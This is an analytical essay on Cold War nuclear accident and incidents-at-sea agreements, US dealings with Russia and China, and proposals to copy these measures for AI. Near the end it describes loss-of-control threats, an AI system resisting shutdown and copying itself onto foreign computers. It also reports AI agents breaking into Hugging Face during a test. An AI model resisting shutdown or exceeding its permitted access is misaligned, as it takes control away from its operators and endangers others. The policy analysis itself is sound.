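A government may also want to keep some risk of war. Thomas Schelling used the term brinkmanship for deliberately raising a shared risk to make an opponent back down. He compared it to two climbers tied together near the edge of a cliff. If one moves closer to the edge, both are in more danger, and whichever is less willing to bear it gives way. A climber can apply this pressure without threatening to jump, a threat nobody would believe.

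A government can gain from this tactic in a single crisis. With the earlier figures, raising the chance of war by 0.001 brings an expected loss of 10. If doing so gives the government a 30 percent chance of a concession worth 50, the expected gain is 15, which leaves a net gain of 5. The government would lose that net gain under a measure that made the threat impossible. But its rival can use the same tactic in the next crisis. Over many crises, both may win about as often as they lose, while the risk of war adds up.

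Lieshout quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who wrote in 1977 that theory most urgently needed to explain how the "perpetual shadow of war" affects states and how states manipulate it. Governments can manipulate some risks much more easily than others. The United States wanted Moscow to notice when it put its forces on alert in October 1973. But it got no concession from Moscow when a failed chip at NORAD set off an alarm in June 1980, because the Soviet government did not know about the alarm at the time.

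A government that practices brinkmanship should therefore accept measures against accidents but keep its freedom to make threats and raise its alert level. The US-Soviet agreements largely fit this pattern. The 1971 agreement did not restrict alerts, the 1973 agreement left room for nuclear threats in defense of allies, and both sides used the hotline to apply pressure.

The two kinds of risk are connected, though. Schelling's climber is frightening because he might slip. If everyone knew that a government could never lose control of its forces, its dangerous maneuvers would be less frightening, and it would have to rely on deliberate threats that its opponent might not believe. A brinkman may therefore prefer safeguards that are good but not perfect. The 1971 agreement left room for that preference by letting each side choose the safeguards "it deems necessary", though there is no evidence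 that either government weakened a safeguard for this reason.

### Whether safety invites bolder conduct

A safety measure can also lead people to take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. In the same way, admirals might have ordered more close encounters because they trusted the rules for handling them.

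Total risk is the amount of competition multiplied by the risk per unit of competition, such as one encounter between warships. If a measure cuts the risk per unit by a share s while competition grows by a share g, total risk becomes (1 − s)(1 + g) times what it was, so it falls only if g is less than s/(1 − s). If the measure cuts the risk of each encounter by 10 percent, an increase of about 11 percent in encounters cancels the benefit. Encounters would have to double to cancel a 50 percent cut, and rise to five times their original number to cancel an 80 percent cut.

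When increased competition exactly cancels a measure's safety improvement, the two governments may still be satisfied, because they can compete more at the same level of danger. Other countries gain nothing, although a nuclear war would kill their people too. Agreement between two rivals therefore does not prove that a measure has made the world safer.

Soviet strategic warheads increased about fifteenfold between 1963 and 1983, but this increase is a poor test of whether the safety measures kept the total risk of war from rising. If the risk had been proportional to the number of warheads, the measures would have had to cut the risk per warhead by more than 93 percent to keep the total steady, which seems unlikely. However, the risk of a false alarm depends more on warning systems and on how many weapons are ready to fire than on the number of warheads. The formula should also exclude growth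 that the safety measures did not cause. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to build missiles after 1963 without a hotline to encourage it, mainly the American lead.

The objection is more plausible at sea, because the agreement applied to the activity that might have increased. But the Soviet navy had started to expand well before 1972, and the incident figures, though poor, show no sign that danger grew as the navy did. It is also hard to find a Cold War crisis in which a leader took a risk because a hotline was available.

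In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) uses a model that extends Fearon's to argue that a greater advantage for the attacker can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. Most scholars think the world is more dangerous when attacking is easier than defending. The model is about the balance between attack and defense, so it only indirectly supports the idea that safety measures backfire. But it suggests that making one part of a rivalry safer does not necessarily make the whole rivalry less harmful.

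### When to expect agreement

Taken together, these theories expect rivals to agree on a safety measure under the following conditions:

- Both governments believe the danger is real and that the measure reduces it by more than compliance costs, so that G is above zero.
- The measure shifts little advantage to either side, with d below G/(1 + 2k), or the side that gains more can compensate the other.
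- Any remaining advantage would not help a rival to attack or to extract concessions later.
- Cheating brings little, or the other side can detect it quickly.
- The possible versions of the agreement are nearly equal in value, so that neither side has much reason to hold out.
- Neither government relies on the risk in question to put pressure on the other.

In September 1971 the superpowers met these conditions for notifying each other of accidents, but not yet for limiting missiles. The conditions are less useful for predicting when governments will agree, because the hotline probably met most of them months before Moscow accepted it.

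The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is harder to explain. It required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By numbers alone, this was a large shift against Moscow, and a government as sensitive to gaps as Grieco expected should have refused it. Gorbachev may have valued the reduction in danger more than his predecessors had, or cared less about the gap because he no longer expected an American attack. If k falls from 4 to 1, the value of the warhead limit in the earlier example rises from −55 to 35 − 10 × 3 = 5, and the state accepts it.

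## The same measures with Russia and China since 1991

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia took over the Soviet agreements with the United States on nuclear accidents, encounters at sea and notifications. China had signed none of them. It had a small nuclear force and a navy that stayed mostly near its coast. If the measures had worked only because two equal and frightened superpowers wanted them, they should have worked less well with Russia once the fear faded, and worse still with China.

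### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The four-stage rocket climbed to about 1,450 kilometers, much higher than earlier rockets from the site. To the crew of a Russian warning radar, it looked like a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. One missile could not destroy Russia's arsenal, but Russian planners feared that an enemy might explode a single warhead high above the country to blind its radars before the main attack.

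Weeks earlier, Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch. The Russian Foreign Ministry received the notice but did not pass it on. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, who had a briefcase that connected him to his nuclear commanders. Within minutes the radar showed the rocket moving away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks popular accounts exaggerate the danger. Relations with the West were fairly good, and nothing else suggested an attack. Yeltsin also had a reason to appear vigilant, because his war in Chechnya was going badly. But nobody disputes that the notice failed. The 1988 launch agreement did not apply, because Norway was not a party to it and the rocket was not a weapon.

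Washington and Moscow then took the more ambitious step of monitoring missile warnings together. Around New Year 2000, when engineers worried that computers would misread the date, Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air base in Colorado and watched for false alarms. That June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would have shared warning data and could have asked each other about a puzzling rocket launch. The plan revived the joint staffing that negotiators had given up in the 1980s.

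The center never opened. The two governments argued about taxes and who would pay for any damage, and later about missile defense. They would probably have settled the tax question if they had feared an attack, but in 2000 neither side valued a shared center enough to overcome small obstacles. It seems that good relations can hinder measures to prevent accidents as much as poor relations can.

### Close passes by Russian aircraft

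Relations collapsed after Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. That April, a Russian attack aircraft made twelve low passes near the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Black Sea, and a Russian fighter flew within about 100 feet of the nose of an American reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Okhotsk. In April 2016, two Russian aircraft repeatedly buzzed the same destroyer in the Baltic, one coming within about 30 feet. American officials said the passes looked like simulated attacks, and Secretary of State John Kerry said the ship's rules of engagement would have allowed it to shoot the planes down. In September 2016, a Russian fighter came within ten feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea.

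The 1972 agreement forbids simulated attacks, so it covered some of this conduct. The United States protested, the Russian Defense Ministry replied that its pilots had followed the safety rules, and the passes continued. In 1971 the Soviet navy had wanted help restraining inexperienced captains, but the pilots of 2014 to 2016 appear to have been carrying out a policy of discouraging American forces from approaching Crimea and Kaliningrad. Admirals at a review meeting can correct a reckless pilot, but they can do little about one who is following orders. Nobody opened fire in these encounters, though the patience of American crews explains that at least as well as the agreement does.

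In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the Americans had to bring it down in the water. Moscow denied hitting the drone and complained that it had entered an area that Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine. The Russian defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, nevertheless spoke by telephone with his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, the next day.

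### What survived the end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and accounted for most of the notices the notification centers handled. In the treaty's first twelve years, the centers exchanged more than 25,000 notices under it, or about six a day. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending these notices, and the United States stopped that June. A Russian deputy foreign minister first said that notices of missile tests would end too, but his ministry then said Russia would keep sending them because the 1988 agreement required them independently of New START. The United States took the same position.

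Russia has since given notice when it did not have to. On 21 November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, whose range the 1988 agreement did not cover, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the Russian center had sent an automatic warning thirty minutes earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received a brief one. Without the warning, American officers would have unexpectedly seen an unfamiliar ballistic missile rise from Russia during a war. Peskov said the same week that the line between the two presidents existed and could carry video, but that nobody was using it.

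New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left no treaty limiting either country's nuclear forces. The hotline, the 1971 and 1972 agreements and the notification centers had no such end date, and neither government has announced that it is leaving them. On the day New START expired, the US European Command said the two countries had agreed to resume high-level military talks, which had lapsed in 2021. The latest joint statement came on 19 November 2026, when Xi Jinping, Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and said their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which sets no date for the dialogue and mentions none of the older agreements.

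The larger measures Kennedy had hoped for in 1963 followed but later lapsed, while the small ones remained. The small measures lasted because they took so little effort to maintain, but for the same reason they gave neither government much incentive to save the treaty.

### The collision near Hainan

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up regular meetings of officers to discuss safety at sea and in the air, but it contained no rules of conduct. Some Americans had wanted an agreement modeled on the 1972 one. According to Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who worked on the negotiations at the Pentagon, the State and Defense Departments consistently rejected the idea.

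Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin also got a direct telephone link in 1998. It did not help in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and Jiang did not take Clinton's call for about a week.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The badly damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the island, where China held its crew for eleven days. The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally, but nobody returned his calls for roughly twelve hours. The telephones were working, whereas the delays between Washington and Moscow in October 1962 had technical causes.

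The consultation agreement had no procedure for such an emergency. Officers discussed the collision under the agreement at a special meeting on Guam in September, five months afterward, and again in Beijing in December. They made little progress because China held that the EP-3 should not have been flying off Hainan at all. American and Soviet admirals had been able to argue about how a ship had maneuvered because both accepted that it had a right to be there.

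### China's objection to safety rules

The legal dispute concerns the exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast where the coastal state controls fishing and other resources. China regards foreign military surveillance there as a hostile act that violates the clauses of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reserving the sea for peaceful purposes. The United States holds that a coastal state's rights in the zone concern resources and the environment, and that other countries' planes and ships otherwise keep the freedoms of the high seas. Pedrozo quotes Tommy Koh, who presided over the end of the convention's negotiation, as saying that the text does not clearly state whether such activities are allowed, but that the negotiators generally understood that they were. That understanding favors the American reading, but China can keep arguing because the text is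 unclear.

Chinese officials have compared safety rules to a seat belt for a speeding driver. They say the Americans will fly more patrols off Hainan if the patrols carry less risk, and that rules for meeting safely imply the meetings are legitimate. China objects to the patrols themselves, not just to the risk of accidents. Li Shangfu, then the defense minister, said in June 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

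The objection also fits Joseph Grieco's account of relative gains. In 1972 American and Soviet forces were watching each other all over the world, so rules that made surveillance safer helped both sides. American planes patrol near China far more often than Chinese planes patrol near the United States, so the same rules help the United States more. China may also want to keep some of the danger, in the hope that the United States will decide the patrols aren't worth the risk.

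If so, China has gained little from the danger. The United States resumed its surveillance flights in May 2001, weeks after the collision, with no agreement to make them safer. Rules can also include a clause stating that they don't change either side's legal position. China's interests are changing too, as its navy goes farther from home. Pedrozo himself thinks that with an oceangoing fleet, China might come to accept military activity in these zones, as the Soviet Union came to accept innocent passage in 1989.

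China has been more willing to give notice of missile launches, since doing so doesn't involve the question of who may patrol its coast. It signed an agreement with Russia in 2009 to give such notice, and in September 2024 it told Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific.

### Pedrozo's case against copying the 1972 agreement

Some Americans have objected to such rules as well. By 2012 Admiral Timothy Keating, the retired admiral Eric McVadon and several academics had called for an incidents-at-sea agreement with China. Pedrozo answered that such an agreement would be "a recipe for disaster".

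His first concern was that an agreement would treat the Chinese navy as an equal, and that the prestige might win it a larger share of a defense budget that had been growing by more than 10 percent a year. The Soviet navy had been a global rival, whereas China's had 75 large surface warships to the US Navy's 102, 60 submarines to its 71, and no aircraft carriers to its 11. The argument was reasonable in 2012 but is weaker now, because China has three carriers and more warships than the United States, and it built them without any such agreement. The Soviet precedent also counts against the argument, since prestige gave Gorshkov's officers one reason to keep the rules.

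Pedrozo's legal argument is harder to answer. He thought the 1972 agreement worked because both superpowers wanted their navies free to sail anywhere. He expected that China would instead use negotiations to demand that American ships and planes keep a fixed distance from its coast, then try to widen that distance until surveillance stopped. The Americans had refused fixed distances in 1972, but he doubted they would be as firm with China. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about innocent passage for the first seventeen years of their agreement, and it was useful for everything else. The encounter rules that the United States accepted in 2014 did not require it to keep a fixed distance from China's coast.

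He was also right that navies were only part of the problem. After 2001 Chinese military pilots intercepted American planes more carefully, and the Chinese navy largely stepped back, but other vessels took its place. On 8 March 2009 a Chinese navy intelligence ship, two civilian patrol vessels and two cargo ships surrounded the *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. The cargo ships tried to snag the sonar cable it was towing, then halted in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop. That May, two fishing boats came within ninety feet of another American surveillance ship, the *Victorious*, whose crew turned a water hose on them. An agreement between navies would not have bound any of the civilian crews, although Pedrozo concluded from the videos that they were acting for the government.

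China has since merged most of its maritime patrol agencies into a coast guard, which it put under military command in 2018, so a broader agreement could now cover more of these ships. The fishing boats would remain a problem, because a government that uses them for their deniability has no reason to sign an agreement about them.

Pedrozo's remaining arguments are weaker. He called the 1972 agreement a Cold War instrument that would define China as an adversary. He said that China broke its promises to its neighbors, but Washington did not trust Moscow in 1972 either, and relied on an annual meeting where it could complain. He also said that the ordinary rules for preventing collisions were enough, and Admiral Gary Roughead, the head of the US Navy, said the same in 2011. But the captains whose ships collided in the Sea of Japan in 1967 had those rules too, and quoted them to each other.

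### The 2014 rules and the refused calls

Despite these objections, the two defense ministries signed two memoranda in November 2014. One provides for voluntary notices of major military activities, and the other sets rules of behavior for encounters at sea. In 2015 they added rules for encounters in the air. Neither memorandum is a binding treaty.

| US-China arrangement | What it provides | What it leaves out |
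|---|---|---|
| Presidential telephone link, 1998 | A secure line between the leaders | Any duty to take a call |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Regular meetings of officers on safety | Rules of conduct; emergencies |
| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | A secure line between the defense ministries | Any duty to take a call |
| Memorandum on military activities, 2014 | Notices of policy documents and exercises | Compulsory notice |
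| Memorandum on encounters, 2014 and 2015 | Rules on safe distance, signals and radio contact for military ships and aircraft | Coast guards and fishing boats; where patrols may go |

The rules did not prevent dangerous encounters. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer passed about 45 yards from the American destroyer *Decatur* near a disputed reef. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. These are American figures, and the Pentagon decides what counts as risky. Even so, they suggest that Chinese conduct depended more on politics than on the rules. Pilots flew more carefully after 2001, when there were no rules, and became less careful after 2021 even though the rules were in place. American officials reported fewer dangerous intercepts after Xi and President Biden agreed in November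 2023 to reopen military talks.

China had suspended those talks, as it often does to show displeasure. It canceled several military dialogues in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Austin immediately asked to speak to Defense Minister Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defense ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere.

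Five weeks later Shoigu took Austin's call about the drone, even though the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia and its relations with Moscow were far worse than with Beijing. So hostility alone cannot explain why the Russian minister answered and the Chinese minister did not. Moscow had decades of practice in treating such calls as routine, while Beijing tends to treat them as a favor it can withdraw.

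China refused military talks again after they had resumed. In November 2024 its defense minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin in Laos, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, noted that this was the first breakdown in a year. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy had considered a similar protest but decided to go to Moscow for the annual review anyway.

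Another difficulty is that few Chinese officers are allowed to speak to a foreign government in a crisis before the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position. The Soviet Politburo also made decisions collectively, and Kosygin once left Johnson waiting more than eight hours, but Johnson's messages did reach him. China's defense minister deals mainly with foreign militaries and does not command forces, so even if he answers, he may know little and be unable to order anything. The Americans therefore pressed for contact with the commanders whose ships and planes encounter theirs. The first such call, between Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Wu Yanan, took place in September 2024.

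### The memorandum of September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterward the two governments said their militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The eight deliverables and understandings also included a channel for AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the Chinese statement as light on details. It also quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the military talks as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

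As of early December 2026, neither government had announced signing the memorandum. Cynthia Carras of the US Department of War and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of China led talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the officials discussed additional channels, and the Americans expected to continue discussions with the Chinese military in the coming months. A statement in Chinese and English from China's Ministry of National Defense, *国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), mentioned avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation" but gave no date for a signature.

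Unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that the two sides had hoped to finish the memorandum before their leaders met again in Shenzhen, according to Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026). The sources also said that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the talks. If they are right, the hesitation this time was American. The leaders met on 19 November and agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the memorandum.

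The older arrangements were meanwhile working normally. US and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under the 1998 agreement, reviewed how the encounter rules had worked that year and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Regular meetings like this kept the Soviet agreement useful, but the US-Chinese meetings have yet to survive a serious quarrel over Taiwan.

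The memorandum's value will depend on whether it specifies who must answer and how soon. The 1963 hotline memorandum required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Moscow hardly needed that clause, but a similar one would be a real change in Beijing. Without one, another telephone line would have the same weakness as the 1998 and 2008 lines.

New technology may also make hotlines less reliable. *Lost Signals* (Murphy, 2026), a report for the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, examines whether leaders can still trust their hotlines in a crisis and proposes political as well as technical remedies. The institute is also promoting a more resilient global system for crisis messages. The concern is reasonable, since an attacker could disable a ground station or imitate a leader's voice. Equipment has already failed at least once, when the Pentagon's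 link to the Russian military was down on 11 September 2001. But a better line would not have carried Norway's notice from the Foreign Ministry to the radar crew in 1995, or made anyone in Beijing pick up the telephone in 2001 or 2023.

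## Proposals to copy the agreements for AI, 2019 to 2026

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, published an article recommending the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model for measures between the United States and China, including on military AI. His government had long objected that safety rules would only make American patrols easier. Since then, researchers in both countries have proposed AI versions of the hotline, the accident notices, the naval rules and the notification centers.

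### Rules for autonomous craft

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out an early and detailed list of proposals in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They offered the proposals for discussion and did not endorse all of them. One was an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for drones and other craft that choose some of their actions without a human operator. States would agree on how such craft behave near foreign forces and tell each other about deployments in disputed areas. Their militaries would discuss any incidents, possibly over a hotline. States might also mark each craft with paint, lights or a radio signal to show how much it can do on its own, and close some areas to autonomous craft.

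Horowitz and Scharre saw an advantage in rules about conduct, because a foreign navy can see what a drone does but can't read its program. For example, a government could announce that its drones will fire only after someone fires at them. If every government kept to this, no drone should start a fight. But a drone programmed to follow the rule could still start one if a faulty sensor falsely detected an attack. Markings are less reliable than conduct, because a government can use them to deceive and a foreign crew can misunderstand them.

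The same report suggests that governments promise to leave every decision to launch nuclear weapons to a human, and to keep nuclear weapons off submarines and aircraft that have no crew. As far as the two researchers knew, no country had such nuclear-armed craft in service. They expected cheating on the first promise to do little harm, because most states would sign only if it matched what they already did. This is the shallow cooperation that George Downs and his colleagues described in 1996. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want a system that retaliates automatically, and if the promise rules that out, it may be quicker to launch on a false alarm.

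The definitions in the encounter rules that the United States and China adopted in 2014 seem to leave out uncrewed warships, as Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024). Under the rules, for instance, crews should not shine lasers at people, but nothing forbids them from blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. Shugart finds a similar gap in the 1972 agreement. He thinks the Russian fighter that struck an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 would have broken that agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

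He describes three options. The United States could announce on its own that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft. It could persuade China to amend the rules. Or the two governments could negotiate further duties to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft, define types of area where these craft must be unarmed, and signal when one has "gone rogue", meaning its operators no longer control it.

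The rogue signal resembles Article 2 of the 1971 agreement, which required each side to report its own nuclear accidents. If a drone sending the signal strayed toward a foreign ship, the captain could avoid or disable it without suspecting an attack. A government could also send the signal falsely to excuse a deliberate provocation, but that would give the other side a good reason to shoot the craft down.

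Shugart expects such measures to help much less in a full crisis. Scenario exercises suggested that both sides might then choose to confront each other with drones, because no one dies when a drone is lost.

### Hotlines, notices and regular talks

In 2023 OpenAI and a research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published the results of a workshop on foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the participants' proposals: crisis hotlines, shared information about incidents, published descriptions of each model, labels for AI-generated content, joint tests and simulated crises, and shared data and evaluations. These measures were all voluntary, and companies could carry out many of them without their governments.

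*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (2024), by four of the participants, develops the idea of sharing results from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If a government tells its rival about a flaw that its testers found, and the flaw later causes an incident, the rival has more reason to believe that the incident was an accident. Similarly, Moscow could believe what Johnson wrote about the American carriers in June 1967 because Soviet ships were watching them. But a rival that learns of a flaw could exploit it before it is fixed. A government would therefore prefer to disclose flaws it had already fixed, but those can't explain a later incident.

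*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a close copy of the 1963 and 1971 agreements. The United States and China would set up a hotline for AI incidents or explicitly agree to use an existing one. They would also sign an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", which could require each country to notify the other of new military systems that use AI and of major training runs, the long computations that produce new models.

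A notice of a training run reveals much more than a notice of a missile launch. The other side's sensors would detect the missile anyway but may not detect the training run, so the notice would tell a competitor when to expect a new model. Christian Ruhl compares requiring such notices with a 2023 US executive order that required companies to report training runs to their own government. But reporting to one's own government is far easier than reporting to a rival, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

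Colin Kahl, a former American defense official, made a longer list of proposals in a reply published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Each side would announce peacetime exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms, and afterward share what it learned about safety. Announcing exercises would fill a gap that Able Archer exposed in 1983. A human would have to authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters at sea or in the air. The two governments would agree on a procedure for explaining unintended actions by military AI. They would also promise not to use AI to fake each other's official messages or interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

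Two 2026 proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, would require governments to do little more than talk. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue based on the 1998 maritime consultation agreement. Officials would meet regularly to agree on definitions, exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set up procedures for notices, and review incidents afterward. The 1998 agreement is a modest model, since it did little to help after the 2001 collision near Hainan.

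In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose a channel for urgent notices between the two governments. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, through malfunction, misuse or acting outside its operators' control. Elmgren and Koh count only sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. Notices would be voluntary and limited to technical facts, without intelligence or disputes about blame. The governments would use other channels for attacks that a state clearly carried out. Staff would also exchange routine messages to stay in practice. The State Department, which already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, could host the American end jointly with a government center that tests AI models. China's Foreign Ministry and internet regulator could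 host the Chinese end.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments exchange technical best practices without any negotiation and keep export controls off the agenda.

### The argument for copying them

Most of these proposals depend on an argument of this kind:

1. AI creates risks that the United States and China share.
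2. Some measures reduce these risks without giving either country much advantage.
3. The two governments can keep such measures apart from their competition over AI.
4. They will therefore adopt the measures while they continue to compete.

The fourth statement doesn't strictly follow from the others. For example, both superpowers wanted a hotline in 1962 but had not yet agreed on one. A government may want to keep some of the risk, as Shugart thinks Beijing does in military encounters near China. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. This is evidence that rivals can adopt such a measure, but the governments could still leave the channel unused.

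There is good evidence that the US and Chinese governments both worry about AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) identifies common ground in more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), China groups AI security incidents with natural disasters in its emergency planning. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems.

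But the United States and China may be worried about different things. Elmgren and Koh cite concern in both countries about Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic released only to selected users because it was so good at hacking. An American official might fear that criminals will steal it, while a Chinese official might fear that the American government will use it. The two governments could sensibly work together only against the theft.

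### Three dangers and the measures that fit them

**AI could make a military crisis worse.** The result could be an inadvertent war. A naval officer can follow an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but Horowitz and Scharre doubted that a machine could interpret such an order sensibly. They also feared that automated forces would fight faster than leaders could follow, and that a drone without a radio link might keep fighting after a cease-fire. AI systems have become much better at interpreting instructions since 2021, but the problems of speed and lost communication remain.

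The 1972 naval agreement fits this danger best. Its rules concerned visible conduct, and its annual reviews gave each navy a chance to correct the other. Such reviews might work better for drones in one respect. To satisfy a Soviet complaint, the US Navy had to get its pilots to fly differently, but it could correct a whole fleet of drones with a software update if its engineers understood the fault. Notices of exercises would help too, but neither measure would do much to stop a government from deliberately sending drones to harass foreign ships.

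**The other side could mistake an AI accident for an attack.** *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gives the examples of a mistaken warning and an unintended cyber operation. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, fears that a distrustful government would have too little time and information to recognize the accident, and might retaliate. The hotline and the 1971 agreement were meant for this kind of danger. An American message that an intrusion was unintended would serve the same purpose as one explaining a stray missile.

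The message would be harder to believe, though. A lone missile looks like an accident, but an AI program that mistakenly breaks into a Chinese power company's network looks much like an American spy operation. Governments routinely deny spying, so a denial alone would do little to convince Beijing. Washington would do better to tell it which accounts and computers the program was using and how to shut the program out. A spy agency would not want to reveal this, so offering it would make the explanation more credible. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, similarly argues in a reply to Sisson that crisis channels need technical ways to tell a failure from a hostile act.

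**A developer could lose control of its own AI system.** The system might act against its operators' wishes and prevent them from shutting it down. The 1971 agreement fits this danger only in part, because it left the weapon's owner to deal with the accident and mainly required the other side to avoid overreacting. An AI system could copy itself onto computers in other countries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that no country could deal with a major incident of this type alone without violating other countries' sovereignty. A government that received a warning would therefore have to act, for instance by ordering companies to disconnect computers. None of the Cold War agreements described here required the receiving side to do anything comparable.

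In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Xiao notes that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the incident, and sees this as showing the importance of international cooperation. But Z.ai had published the model for anyone to use, so the case is weak evidence of whether the American and Chinese governments would help each other. It does suggest that openly published technology can help in an emergency even when governments are not talking.

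### Warning a rival during a race

The Cold War agreements could be useful while both arsenals grew because most of the accidents they addressed could happen without a race. A chip could fail at NORAD whether the Soviet Union had 5,000 warheads or 40,000. With AI, however, a race may itself make loss of control more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build AI far more capable than humans would leave less time to make such systems reliably do what people intend, draw money and people away from safety research, hinder cooperation and encourage secrecy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the risk of losing control grows if AI systems quickly design better ones, and that a race makes this more serious.

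A warning might then increase the danger, because a competitor can learn from it how far the sender has got. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is 10 percent, and a warning helps defenders reduce it to 7 percent. If the warning also prompts the competitor to speed up, the risk doubles to 14 percent. With a one-in-four chance that the competitor speeds up, the average risk after the warning is 8.75 percent, which is still lower than without it. With a one-in-two chance, the average rises to 10.5 percent, and it would have been safer not to send the warning.

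*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) studies the same problem in an economic model of competing AI laboratories, using invented numbers. (This is not the Jeffrey Ding who studied coded locks.) If a laboratory's only gain from a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when it expects the risk to fall. Voluntary warnings then reduce the risk on average, even though some of them make the rival speed up.

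This result gives some theoretical support to the voluntary notices that Elmgren and Koh propose. Rewards for reporting can undo the result, because a laboratory may then send a warning to collect the reward. In Ding's model, a larger reward produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to prompt a rival's pursuit. A limited reward lowers the risk only if the laboratory would suffer little from an accident and so has little other reason to warn. The most advanced laboratories are probably the first to see a new danger, but in the model they withhold warnings more often because a rival's pursuit harms them more.

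The receiver of a warning may react differently if it believes it is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) asked people to choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and links unsafe choices to falling behind. This is only suggestive, because governments and companies have advisers and much more at stake than participants in an experiment. But a warning that reveals a lead could push the other side toward unsafe development.

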